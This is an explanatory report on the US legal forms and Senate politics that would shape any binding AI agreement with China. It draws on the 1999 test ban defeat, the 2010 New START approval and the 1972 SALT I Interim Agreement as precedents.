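# US domestic political barriers to binding AI agreements with China

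## How the United States commits itself to other countries

An agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) between the United States and China could range from one sentence in a joint statement to a treaty with limits and inspectors. In the United States, the Constitution, a few statutes and a good deal of custom determine who may commit the country to an agreement, who can block it and who can withdraw from it.

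The United States can make a commitment to another country in four ways. A treaty needs the consent of the Senate, and a congressional-executive agreement needs the approval of both chambers of Congress. A president can make a sole executive agreement or a political commitment without any vote, though a political commitment is not legally binding. The United States and China could also each adopt similar rules at home without an agreement, an approach called parallel measures.

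### Two meanings of "binding"

An agreement binds a country under international law when the country has a legal duty to the other side to carry it out. International lawyers call every such agreement between states a treaty. American lawyers use that word only for agreements that have the Senate's consent and call the rest executive agreements. According to The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments*, which reproduces a draft chapter of the American Law Institute's restatement of foreign relations law, the two have the same status internationally. China would have the same legal claim against the United States under either one.

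An agreement can bind the United States without being enforceable in American courts. Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide from Congress's nonpartisan research staff, that some provisions are self-executing, meaning they become federal law as soon as the agreement takes effect. Judges will enforce the others, called non-self-executing, only after Congress passes a law to implement them. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum could not make a non-self-executing treaty obligation override a state's court rules.

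Lower courts have added that no treaty can by itself spend public money, create a crime or raise revenue, because the Constitution reserves those powers to Congress. The Supreme Court has not ruled on this directly, but these limits would probably affect any AI agreement with real force. Inspectors need a budget, and a company has little reason to respect a limit on training new models without a penalty for breaking it. So the House of Representatives, which has no vote on a treaty, would probably vote on the law that implements it.

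An agreement can be binding in one sense but not the other because international law leaves each country to decide how it will carry out its promises. If Congress never passes the implementing law, the United States is still bound by the agreement and is in breach of it. Congress can also put the country in breach by passing a conflicting law later. Under the "last-in-time" rule, when a federal statute and a self-executing treaty conflict, American courts apply the later one. *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, a primer from the American Society of International Law, notes that Congress can override a treaty domestically but breaches the country's international obligations by doing so, and that judges therefore try hard to read the two texts as consistent.

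### The treaty, step by step

Article II of the Constitution gives the president the power to make treaties, but only with the Senate's "advice and consent", which requires a two-thirds vote of the members present. The president's officials negotiate and sign treaties. Senators have had no regular role in negotiations since August 1789, when George Washington asked the Senate in person for advice on treaties with southern Indian nations and, by observers' accounts, vowed never to do it again. Signing a treaty normally does not yet bind the country. The president then sends the text to the Senate, where it goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations.

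The Senate Foreign Relations Committee has no deadline for acting on a treaty. Unlike bills, treaties do not expire at the end of each two-year Congress. According to Legis1's summary of the Congressional Research Service's account, they can sit in committee for years and sometimes decades. Inaction is the easiest way to stop a treaty because opponents do not have to win a vote or explain their opposition.

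Once the committee reports a treaty, it goes on the Senate's Executive Calendar, and the Senate must wait a day before considering it unless senators unanimously waive the delay. The Senate considers the text first and may amend it, though an amendment takes effect only if the other country agrees. Senators then turn to the resolution of ratification. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) gives the standard wording, in which the Senate resolves to "advise and consent to the ratification" of the treaty.

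Much of the bargaining is over what senators attach to that resolution:

- A reservation changes what the United States owes, and the other party has to accept it.
- An understanding fixes the American reading of a clause without altering it.
- A declaration states the Senate's position on some wider issue the treaty raises.
- Other conditions tell the president to do something, such as certify a fact to the Senate or report to a committee.

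The Senate can attach conditions to its consent to a treaty, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting all of them. Conditions can save a treaty by giving doubtful senators a reason to vote for it, but they can also reopen a finished negotiation. When the Senate considered the Jay Treaty with Britain in 1795, it insisted on suspending an article about trade with the British West Indies. Britain agreed, but China might not accept such a change to an AI treaty.

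The final vote requires two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 are present, that means 67 votes, more than either party has seats, and 34 opponents are enough to defeat the treaty. The president, not the Senate, ratifies the treaty, and may decline to do so even after the Senate consents. If the president ratifies, the two governments usually exchange instruments of ratification and the treaty enters into force. Any implementing legislation has to pass both chambers as a separate bill. The Constitution has no procedure for leaving a treaty, and in modern times presidents have usually withdrawn from treaties on their own.

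### Approval by ordinary law

A congressional-executive agreement requires an act of Congress, passed by majorities in both chambers and signed by the president, instead of a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress used this form as early as 1792, when it authorised the postmaster general to arrange mail deliveries with foreign postmasters. Congress can authorise agreements in advance, as it did in a 2018 law on data-sharing with foreign governments, or approve a finished text, as it did with the trade agreement among the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2020. Courts treat these agreements as equal to federal statutes.

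An ordinary bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but it normally needs 60 votes first for cloture, the vote that ends debate, unless Congress has written special rules to speed it up. Such rules are common for trade agreements. The Congressional Research Service (2023) describes "report-and-wait" laws, which require the executive branch to submit an agreement to Congress and wait for a set time. Some of these laws require Congress to approve the agreement before it can take effect. Under others, the agreement takes effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval, which must pass both chambers and which the president can veto.

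A president can protect an agreement more easily when Congress must pass a law to disapprove it than when Congress must approve it. Overriding a veto of a disapproval law takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the president needs only 34 senators to save the agreement, the same number that can block a treaty. Congress once had a stronger tool, the legislative veto, which let one or both chambers cancel an executive action without the president's signature. The Supreme Court struck it down in *INS v. Chadha* in the 1980s, according to *Congress Can’t Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn’t Know About* (Nixon, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

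A president who lacks 67 votes for an AI treaty could probably send the same text through both chambers as a bill, though the law is less settled than many scholars suggest. Mulligan reports that no court has held the two forms fully interchangeable or set a standard for which agreements must go to the Senate. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement sued over its form, a federal appeals court called the matter a political question and declined to decide it. By custom, presidents have usually sent defence pacts and extradition, human rights, tax and arms control agreements to the Senate. When it consented to several arms control treaties, the Senate declared that it would consider militarily significant limits on US forces or armaments only as treaties, although a 1961 statute allows ordinary legislation as an alternative.

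Within the executive branch, the State Department uses a review called the Circular 175 procedure to pick the form. Its lawyers weigh eight factors:

1. how far the agreement carries commitments or risks for the whole nation
2. whether the parties intend it to affect state laws
3. whether it can work without new legislation
4. past US practice with similar agreements
5. the preference of Congress
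6. the degree of formality the parties want
7. the agreement's duration and urgency
8. international practice

Strict limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, would score high on the first two factors and would probably need legislation. These are reasons to go to Congress in some form. Past practice is a less clear guide because the relevant precedent depends on what AI is compared to. Likening advanced AI to nuclear weapons strengthens the case for a two-thirds Senate vote, while treating it as a matter of commerce favors an ordinary bill.

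Congress can also try to dictate what form an agreement takes. *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, describes a January 2026 Senate bill that would require the Senate's advice and consent before the United States enters or re-enters any international climate agreement. The bill has 23 Republican co-sponsors and no Democratic ones. A similar bill on AI would be easy to draft.

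### What a president can promise alone

A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers. It binds the country under international law as fully as a treaty does, but the president can also end it on his or her own authority. Presidents have used such agreements for major commitments, including the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department's recent reports to Congress cited only the president's Article II powers as authority for a security agreement with Ukraine, economic agreements with countries in the Indo-Pacific and the agreement that set up the Board of Peace.

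The limits of the president's power to make sole executive agreements are uncertain. The Supreme Court has clearly upheld its use to settle claims against foreign governments, partly because Congress had long tolerated the practice. Objections in Congress may not matter on subjects that belong exclusively to the president, such as recognising a foreign government, but they matter a lot elsewhere. Judges often start from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, in which he wrote that presidential power is at its "lowest ebb" when it conflicts with the expressed will of Congress. Courts have also held that a sole executive agreement gives way to a conflicting federal statute on matters the Constitution expressly assigns to Congress.

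Commerce is one of those matters, and it covers most of what AI companies do. A president acting alone could plausibly promise China that the US armed forces will not use AI for a particular task, since the president commands them. It would be harder to promise alone that private American laboratories will stop at some level of capability, because the president has no general power to make them stop.

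Some scholars argue that a president needs no specific authorisation for an agreement if existing law already gives the executive branch the means to carry it out, it requires no change in domestic law and Congress has not expressly opposed it. The Obama administration defended its authority to join the Paris climate agreement along similar lines. A president might defend an AI agreement in the same way, by citing existing powers over exports of advanced chips. Critics reply that every agreement needs a basis in the Constitution, a treaty or an act of Congress, and that power to regulate something does not include power to make international promises about it. The courts have not settled the dispute. An agreement made this way would also last only as long as the underlying statute and the president's willingness to use it.

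### Political commitments and parallel measures

A political commitment avoids these arguments because it is not legally binding. Joint statements, memoranda of understanding and declarations are usually political commitments. In the 1975 Helsinki Accords, 35 countries made promises on borders and human rights during the Cold War that carried great political weight but had no legal force. Congress does not vote on such commitments, and courts do not apply them. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, adds that governments can conclude them quickly and can usually end them at once, without legal sanction for breaking them.

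The United States already uses non-binding instruments for AI. The Congressional Research Service lists a multilateral Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy among those the State Department has reported, along with the memorandum the United States signed with Iran in Islamabad in June 2026. The department has cited only Article II of the Constitution as authority for every one of these instruments. Congress has objected before to commitments made on the president's authority alone, without much effect. In 1969 the Senate resolved that a national commitment, defined to include a promise to use armed force to help a foreign country, could come only from a treaty or legislation. The resolution had no legal force, and bills to make this requirement law have failed.

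Governments can also take parallel measures, in which each writes a similar rule into its own law or policy without promising the other to keep it. They may first reach an informal understanding that both will do so. As secretary of state in 1791, Thomas Jefferson saw an advantage in countries trading favours through their own legislation, because they could drop the arrangement when it became inconvenient, whereas a treaty bound them until both agreed to end it. Under parallel measures, neither government owes the other anything, so neither has to let the other verify that it is keeping its rule.

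Parallel measures can nonetheless be stronger at home than a treaty. If a statute requires AI developers to conduct safety tests, American courts can enforce it from the day it takes effect, while a treaty clause with the same requirement may be unenforceable for years until Congress passes implementing legislation. Parallel measures vary in durability, because a new president can revoke an executive order on the first day in office, but undoing a statute takes another act of Congress.

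### The shrinking share of treaties

According to a count cited by The ALI Adviser, the United States concluded 60 treaties and 27 executive agreements in its first 50 years under the Constitution, and 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989. Treaties therefore fell from about 69% of the total to under 6%. *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020) found that treaty-making had since nearly stopped, while the executive branch still made hundreds of binding agreements a year.

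Even so, of the agreements the United States made from 1946 to 1972, only 5.5% rested on presidential authority alone, while 88.3% rested at least partly on a statute. That statutory support can be weak, because agreements Congress authorises in advance often depend on vague or broad wording, according to the online law journal Just Security. The counts also treat a routine customs arrangement the same as a nuclear arms treaty, so they understate how often major security agreements have gone to the Senate.

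In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko found that treaties last longer than executive agreements. Presidents choose which agreements to send to the Senate, so some of the difference could reflect the agreements themselves rather than the procedure. Nyarko attributes it to the political effort of winning the Senate's consent, which signals to the other country that the commitment is serious. If that is right, a president who bypassed the Senate on an AI agreement would give up some of the credibility China would be bargaining for.

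### The duty to tell Congress

Congress has mostly responded to the decline of the treaty by demanding information. Legislators passed the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 after discovering military agreements they had never heard of. It required the secretary of state to send Congress every executive agreement within 60 days after it took effect. A 2022 amendment required monthly reports instead and made the State Department explain the legal authority for each agreement. It also extended the law to non-binding instruments for the first time, but only if they could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy or if a senior member of one of the two foreign affairs committees has written to the secretary about them.

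The minority party can use the letter rule through a committee's ranking member, the party's senior member on that committee. In April 2025 the ranking member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee used it to request the text of a detention arrangement with El Salvador, which the State Department then supplied. A ranking member could also request the text of a written understanding on AI between American and Chinese officials.

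The law exempts non-binding instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. According to Nixon, the Pentagon identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response to a lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law requires officials to put oral binding agreements in writing but does not explicitly require this for oral non-binding ones. Both gaps would matter for AI, because military uses are an obvious subject for an agreement and leaders may settle things in conversation.

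Compliance is also patchy. *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that the State Department reported 311 agreements and instruments between October 2023 and March 2025, 90 of them late. In fiscal years 1988–1989 and 2005–2007, Congress barred spending on agreements it had not received, but each time funding resumed once the text arrived. Even when a report is on time, Congress gets no vote on the agreement and must pass a law or withhold money to stop it.

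### The forms compared

| Form | Who must consent | Binding in international law? | Do US courts apply it? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President, plus two-thirds of senators present | Yes | Yes if self-executing; otherwise only through implementing legislation | President withdraws, in modern practice without Congress; a later statute can override it at home |
| Congressional-executive agreement | President, plus a majority in each chamber, before or after signature; 60 senators normally needed to end debate | Yes | Yes, on a par with federal statutes, if self-executing or implemented | On any terms Congress has set; where it set none, presidents claim the power to withdraw alone |
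| Sole executive agreement | President alone | Yes | Sometimes; it can override state law but generally yields to federal statutes on matters assigned to Congress | President ends it alone |
| Political commitment | President or other executive officials, with no vote | No | No | Either government can usually drop it at once |
| Parallel measures | Congress for a statute; president or an agency for an order or rule | No | Yes, as ordinary domestic law | Congress repeals the statute; the executive branch revokes the order or rule |

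## Two arms control treaties in the Senate: the 1999 test ban and New START in 2010

A treaty needs more Senate votes than any other form of agreement, and two nuclear treaties show how hard those votes are to get. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would have banned every nuclear explosion, and the Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against. New START (the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty) limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, and the Senate approved it on 22 December 2010, with 71 votes for and 26 against. Democratic presidents signed both treaties, so both needed Republican votes.

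### How the test ban reached the floor

President Bill Clinton signed the test ban treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up until Clinton submitted two unrelated agreements, one on missile defence and one on climate change. He blocked it for almost two years, according to *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, an account by the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such treaties. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators wrote to Helms asking for hearings. In September one of them, Byron Dorgan, threatened to hold up the Senate's other business until it scheduled a vote on the treaty.

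The Democrats did not know how badly they were losing. Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, had been lobbying colleagues in private since the spring. Matthew Rees reported that October, in the Washington Examiner's *The Right Thing for Our Country*, that Kyl's group had found as many as 30 opponents by June, 34 by early September and 44 by the end of that month. Thirty-four was enough to block the treaty, but Helms wanted a cushion in case some senators gave way to White House pressure.

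Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, then offered a quick vote. The Democrats accepted on 1 October, having demanded one so publicly. The agreement bypassed the Foreign Relations Committee, left less than 24 hours for floor debate and allowed each party's leadership a single amendment. Senators held three days of hearings, compared with 23, by the White House's count, for an earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The limit on amendments probably hurt the treaty's chances as much as the lack of time did, because it left little room for conditions that might have won over doubtful senators.

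Within days both sides could see that the treaty would fail, and 62 senators, many of them Republicans who opposed it, signed a letter asking for a delay. But changing the agreement required the consent of all 100 senators, and Kyl, Helms and a few others refused. They objected partly for political reasons and partly because a country that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending, so a delay would have kept restricting American tests. On 13 October the Democrats tried to stop the Senate from returning to the treaty and lost by 55 to 45. The roll call in the Congressional Record shows that the four Republicans who voted for the treaty that evening sided with their party on this motion.

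### The objections to the test ban

Richard Lugar of Indiana was the most important critic because he had managed several arms control treaties for the Senate and supported them all. Lugar (1999), in *Statement by Senator Lugar (R-IN) in Opposition of the CTBT*, argued that the United States could not detect explosions below a few kilotons and that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a cavern. The treaty allowed an on-site inspection only if 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council voted for it, and the inspected country could close off 50 square kilometres. Governments also disagreed about what counted as a test. Russia thought the treaty permitted some very small nuclear experiments that the United States considered banned.

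The CIA had similar doubts. It had concluded that it could not monitor low-level Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance, according to a Washington Post report that the American Institute of Physics (AIP) summarised at the time. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that a test small enough to escape detection would not be militarily significant.

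Republicans also worried that American warheads would become less reliable without testing. The United States had not tested a weapon since 1992 and was spending $4.5 billion a year on a programme of simulations and experiments to keep its warheads reliable without nuclear explosions. Lugar called the programme unproven and doubted that it would be fully working before about 2010. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, testified that confidence in the weapons would inevitably decline, and objected to a ban with no end date. The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories told senators that the country was entering "uncharted waters", but supported the treaty if the programme was fully funded. Clinton had promised to consider withdrawing from the treaty if officials could no longer certify a critical weapon, but this reassured few Republicans.

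An AI treaty with China would face versions of both objections. Senators would ask whether the United States could detect a secret training run and whether American laboratories could resume work quickly enough if China cheated.

The treaty received 48 votes, 19 short of the 67 it needed, according to the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999). Forty-four Democrats and four Republicans voted for it. Fifty Republicans and one independent voted against it, and Robert Byrd, a Democrat, answered "present". Even with all 45 Democrats, Clinton would have needed 22 of the 54 Republicans.

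The Senate rejected the test ban despite broad public support. *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (Kimball 1999) cites a June 1999 poll in which 82% of Americans, and 80% of Republicans, wanted the Senate to approve the treaty. The vote blocked a legal obligation not to test, but it did not restart testing. Clinton kept the 1992 moratorium, and George W. Bush, who opposed the treaty while running for president, supported the moratorium too.

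### New START and its price

President Barack Obama needed far fewer Republican votes for New START. In December 2010 Democrats and two independents allied with them held 58 seats, so he needed nine Republicans if every senator voted. His administration also prepared senators much better, briefing them in private five times in 2009, while the negotiations were still going on. The Foreign Relations Committee then held 12 hearings and approved the treaty by 14 to 4, with three Republicans in favour, according to its report, *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010).

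The administration again had to satisfy Kyl, who this time made his support conditional on more money for the factories and laboratories that maintain nuclear warheads. In May 2010 it offered a ten-year plan worth $80 billion. On 16 November Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish the treaty that year. The next day the administration delivered a revised plan he had requested, which raised the total to $85 billion, as the Arms Control Association recounted in *Sen. Kyl Attempts to Kill New START with More Quibbles*. According to a fact sheet by Reif, an arms control analyst, the plan also projected $100 billion for missiles, submarines and bombers.

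Kyl voted no anyway, but the money helped win over others. Lamar Alexander, the third-ranking Republican in the Senate, gave the $85 billion as one of his reasons for voting yes. Without it, he said, the country might be left with "a collection of wet matches". The letters behind his decision are in the Congressional Record's *New START Treaty* (2010). In them, Alexander and another Republican, Thad Cochran, joined two Democrats in promising Obama their votes for both the treaty and the funding. Obama promised in return to pursue the programme for as long as he was president, but he could not bind his successors.

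How much of this money was new is open to dispute. John McCain, the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee, cited estimates that about $70 billion of the original $80 billion would only keep the weapons complex running at its existing level. If so, Obama won votes partly by promising to continue funding existing work.

The Senate attached 14 conditions, three understandings and 12 declarations to its consent, all printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010). Among other things, the conditions required the president to:

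- certify, before the treaty took effect and every year afterwards, that the United States could monitor Russian compliance
- report to Congress within 60 days if it funded less than the ten-year plan, and explain whether staying in the treaty still made sense
- tell Russia that the United States would go on developing missile defences
- consult the leaders of the Foreign Relations Committee before a joint US-Russian commission considered certain changes to the treaty's operation, in case a change amounted to an amendment that needed the Senate's consent

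The last of these conditions would be a serious problem for an AI treaty. Technical limits on frontier AI would probably need frequent revision, and under a similar condition senators could argue that each revision needed another two-thirds vote.

None of this altered the treaty's text, so Russia did not have to renegotiate it. The Senate voted down every change to the text that Republicans proposed. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START* reports the votes from the last week: 66 to 32 to begin debate, 67 to 28 to end it, and 71 to 26 on the treaty. All 58 Democrats and independents voted for the treaty, along with 13 Republicans, and 26 Republicans voted against it. Three more Republicans were absent, which lowered the two-thirds threshold to 65, so seven Republican votes would have been enough.

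Obama took a risk by forcing the vote before Christmas, but waiting would probably have been worse. Republicans had gained six Senate seats in November, so from January approval by a full Senate would have required 14 Republican votes. Only 13 Republicans voted for the treaty in December, and three of them were about to leave office.

### Did verification or party decide the votes?

Kyl (1999) argued in *The Real Story* that the Senate rejected the test ban because it was a bad treaty, not because of politics. Clinton called the vote partisan politics of the worst kind. Kimball, who had campaigned for the treaty, agreed with Clinton but also blamed him for starting to lobby only after the Senate had scheduled the vote.

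The Chemical Weapons Convention, a worldwide ban on poison gas, is a test of the two explanations. The Senate consented to it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. The president, the Republican leaders and the number of Democratic senators (45) were the same as in the 1999 test ban vote.

| Treaty | Vote | Republican votes needed in a full Senate | Republican votes won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 74–26 | 22 of 55 | 29 |
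| Test ban, 1999 | 48–51, one "present" | 22 of 54 | 4 |
| New START, 2010 | 71–26 | 9 of 42 | 13 |

Republican support fell from 29 votes for the chemical weapons treaty in 1997 to four for the test ban two and a half years later, and partisanship alone cannot explain the drop. Lugar attributed it to verification. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection went ahead unless the treaty's council voted to stop it, whereas the test ban required a vote to start one. Republicans accepted the chemical weapons treaty's rule even though it opened private American chemical plants to international inspectors. The White House also had time in 1997 to negotiate more than 20 conditions with Republicans. Lott voted for the chemical weapons treaty, and conservatives harshly criticized him for it. Between the two votes, the House impeached Clinton.

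The 1999 and 2010 roll calls also count against a purely partisan explanation. Of the 19 Republicans who opposed the test ban and later voted on New START, 12 opposed the second treaty and 7, including Lugar, supported it. The president was a Democrat both times, but New START provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, lasted ten years instead of indefinitely, and was accompanied by money for the nuclear arsenal.

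The best evidence of partisanship is the contrast between New START and George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty, which cut Russian and American warheads. The Senate approved the Moscow Treaty 95 to 0 in 2003, although it had no verification provisions of its own. It relied on inspections under an older agreement that would expire in 2009, three years before the new limits applied, and some senators asked about that gap. In 2010, with a Democrat in the White House, McCain criticised New START's "permissive approach to verification", and two-thirds of the Republicans who voted rejected the treaty, against the advice of the country's military leadership and six former Republican secretaries of state.

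Verification seems to matter most to the few senators in the opposing party who are willing to cross party lines, and partisanship determines how many of them there are. Opponents who have already decided can still make sincere and well-prepared arguments about inspections. In 1999, Kyl had 44 votes against the test ban before any hearing was held, yet NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, calls the Republican case "detailed" and "well-researched", whatever the leadership's motives were.

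The number of seats can matter more than either. A third of Republicans backed New START. If the same share had backed the test ban, it would have won about 18 Republican votes and still fallen four votes short. So good inspections alone would not get an AI treaty through a closely divided Senate. It would help if a Republican president submitted the treaty. The Washington Times (2010) noted that New START was the first arms deal with Russia negotiated by a Democratic administration that the Senate approved.

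### Treaties since 2010

New START passed with fewer yes votes than any earlier ratified arms control pact of its kind, according to The Washington Times. John Kerry, who managed the treaty on the floor, said the day before the vote that "70 votes is yesterday's 95." Since then, even 70 votes has become rare for anything contested. In December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for a United Nations convention on disability rights, five votes short of the two-thirds needed, with only eight Republicans in favour. The Senate has not approved another major arms control treaty since New START.

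The few treaties the Senate still approves tend to be less divisive, such as the admission of Finland and Sweden to NATO in 2022 (95 to 1) or agreements on double taxation. The main exception is the Kigali Amendment, a worldwide agreement to phase down certain refrigerant gases, which passed in September 2022 by 69 to 27. American manufacturers wanted it, and Congress had written the phase-down into domestic law two years earlier. An AI treaty might also have a better chance if Congress passed the domestic rules first.

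New START took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and in 2021 the United States and Russia used its one permitted extension, of five years, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. The extension did not need a new Senate vote. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits in place, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months.

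Those six months passed without a replacement. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). China has resisted a three-way treaty, partly because its arsenal is smaller than the other two, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November, agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. That agreement is a political commitment. If the three ever agree on numerical limits, senators can point out that the 2010 resolution repeated their usual demand for a treaty, which would again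 need the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

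## The 1972 missile freeze, approved by ordinary law

On 26 May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two nuclear agreements in Moscow from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against incoming missiles, and Nixon sent it to the Senate alone. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Nixon sent it to both chambers for approval by joint resolution, which made it a congressional-executive agreement. The Interim Agreement is probably the best precedent for putting a binding AI agreement through Congress as a bill.

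### What the Interim Agreement froze

Neither country could start building fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, or convert launchers for light or older missiles to hold modern heavy ones. The agreement also capped missile submarines and the launchers on them. The State Department (1972) gave these figures in the letter submitting both agreements to Nixon:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
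|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, built or under construction | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

The United States could exceed 656 submarine launchers, and the Soviet Union 740, only by dismantling an older launcher for each new one. The freeze therefore allowed a total of about 1,710 American launchers and 2,358 Soviet ones. Administration officials told Congress that American leads in multiple warheads, bombers, overseas bases and technology made up for the gap. The agreement did not limit those advantages, and the United States could keep fitting newer missiles into its existing launchers.

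Each side monitored the other with satellites and other means of its own, without inspectors, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide things from it. The freeze would last five years unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner, and either country could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

### Why Nixon went to both chambers

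The State Department justified submitting the Interim Agreement for approval by ordinary law on the grounds that it was "limited in scope and time" and would hold only until the two countries negotiated a fuller treaty. The ABM Treaty, by contrast, had no end date. The official narrative reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021) likewise calls the freeze a "holding action". The 1961 statute on arms limits allowed approval either as a treaty or by ordinary law.

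Only two senators opposed either agreement, so Nixon did not choose a joint resolution because he lacked Senate votes. This makes the freeze a weaker precedent for a president who uses ordinary law because they cannot get 67 Senate votes. The freeze could also take effect only if the ABM Treaty did, so a third of the Senate could have stopped both by voting against the treaty.

### The votes and the Jackson amendment

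The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved both agreements unanimously in July, after removing Republican language that praised Nixon, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Changes in Pact Text*. The joint resolution then took two more months. The record of the vote to end debate comes from the Senate's list of *Cloture Motions*, and records of the other votes come from Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls.

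| Date in 1972 | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | House passes the joint resolution | 330–7 |
| 14 September | Senate ends debate | 76–15 |
| 14 September | Senate adopts the Jackson amendment | 56–35 |
| 14 September | Senate passes the amended resolution | 88–2 |
| 25 September | House accepts the Senate's version | 308–4 |

In 1972, ending debate in the Senate required two-thirds of the senators voting, the same share needed to approve a treaty. The Senate lowered the requirement to 60 senators in 1975, so approving an agreement by ordinary law is easier now than it was under Nixon.

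The delay was over an amendment by Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State who distrusted détente with Moscow. Jackson objected to the Soviet lead in launchers and argued that in a permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers", according to a press account in the Congressional Record (1972). The administration accepted his view only after he dropped a harsher proposal threatening to end the freeze in response to Soviet conduct. In remarks kept by the Ford Library, Hugh Scott, the Senate Republican leader, told reporters that the amendment was blocking a deal on how long to debate.

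The amendment did not change the freeze but asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The request was not binding, but later presidents followed it. American negotiators entered the next talks, SALT II, seeking equal numbers of missiles and bombers as a main aim, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The 1974 Vladivostok agreement, which Firmage and Henry analysed in a law article, set a ceiling of 2,400 for each side.

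Jackson never settled on what had to be equal. Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009), by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, quotes him asking at different times for equal numbers of launchers, for numbers adjusted for the weight the missiles could carry, and for a balance that included bombers. Krepon thinks Jackson wanted an amendment that was hard to vote against, so he could later judge how well the negotiators had met it. When President Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty in 1979, Jackson found it badly deficient.

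A senator could likewise ask for equality with China in an AI agreement without saying whether that meant equality in chips, data centres or the size of training runs. In any area where the United States was ahead, many senators would see equal limits as a concession.

### The statute behind the choice

Section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, now 22 U.S.C. 2573(b), prohibits any action under that act "or any other Act" that would obligate the United States to reduce or limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". The exceptions are when the president acts under the treaty-making power or Congress authorises the step through further legislation. Until Congress added the words about military significance in 1994, the prohibition covered any limit, however small.

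Nixon's lawyers had to interpret the statute within weeks of the Moscow summit. The two governments had agreed that, while they awaited approval, neither would do anything the new agreements prohibited. Congress had not authorised this standstill, and the defence secretary had already suspended work on a missile defence site in Montana. In *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* (1972), the Justice Department concluded that the standstill was legal, though it conceded that "a technical argument to the contrary could be made". It reasoned that Congress had meant to stop presidents from limiting arms on their own, and Nixon was asking for Congress's approval. It also read the statute's phrase "pursuant to the treaty making power" to include temporary steps a president takes while negotiating, as well as finished treaties.

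On that reading, a president who signed an AI agreement with China could pause a military AI project while Congress considered the text. But the argument would be much weaker if the president never submitted the agreement. The department also relied on the president's power to withhold money Congress had appropriated, a power Congress restricted in 1974.

Presidents have more freedom when they promise nothing binding, because the statute covers only actions that "obligate" the country. After the freeze expired in October 1977, Washington and Moscow each announced that they would keep observing it while talks continued. Carter and then Ronald Reagan also kept broadly to the limits in SALT II, which the Senate never approved. Reagan could end that policy without a vote in Congress, and did so on 27 May 1986, announcing that SALT limits would no longer determine the size of American forces (quoted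 in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*). Ladha (2012), in *Whither the Treaty?*, lists four main forms of American arms control: treaties, executive agreements, non-binding pledges and unilateral action.

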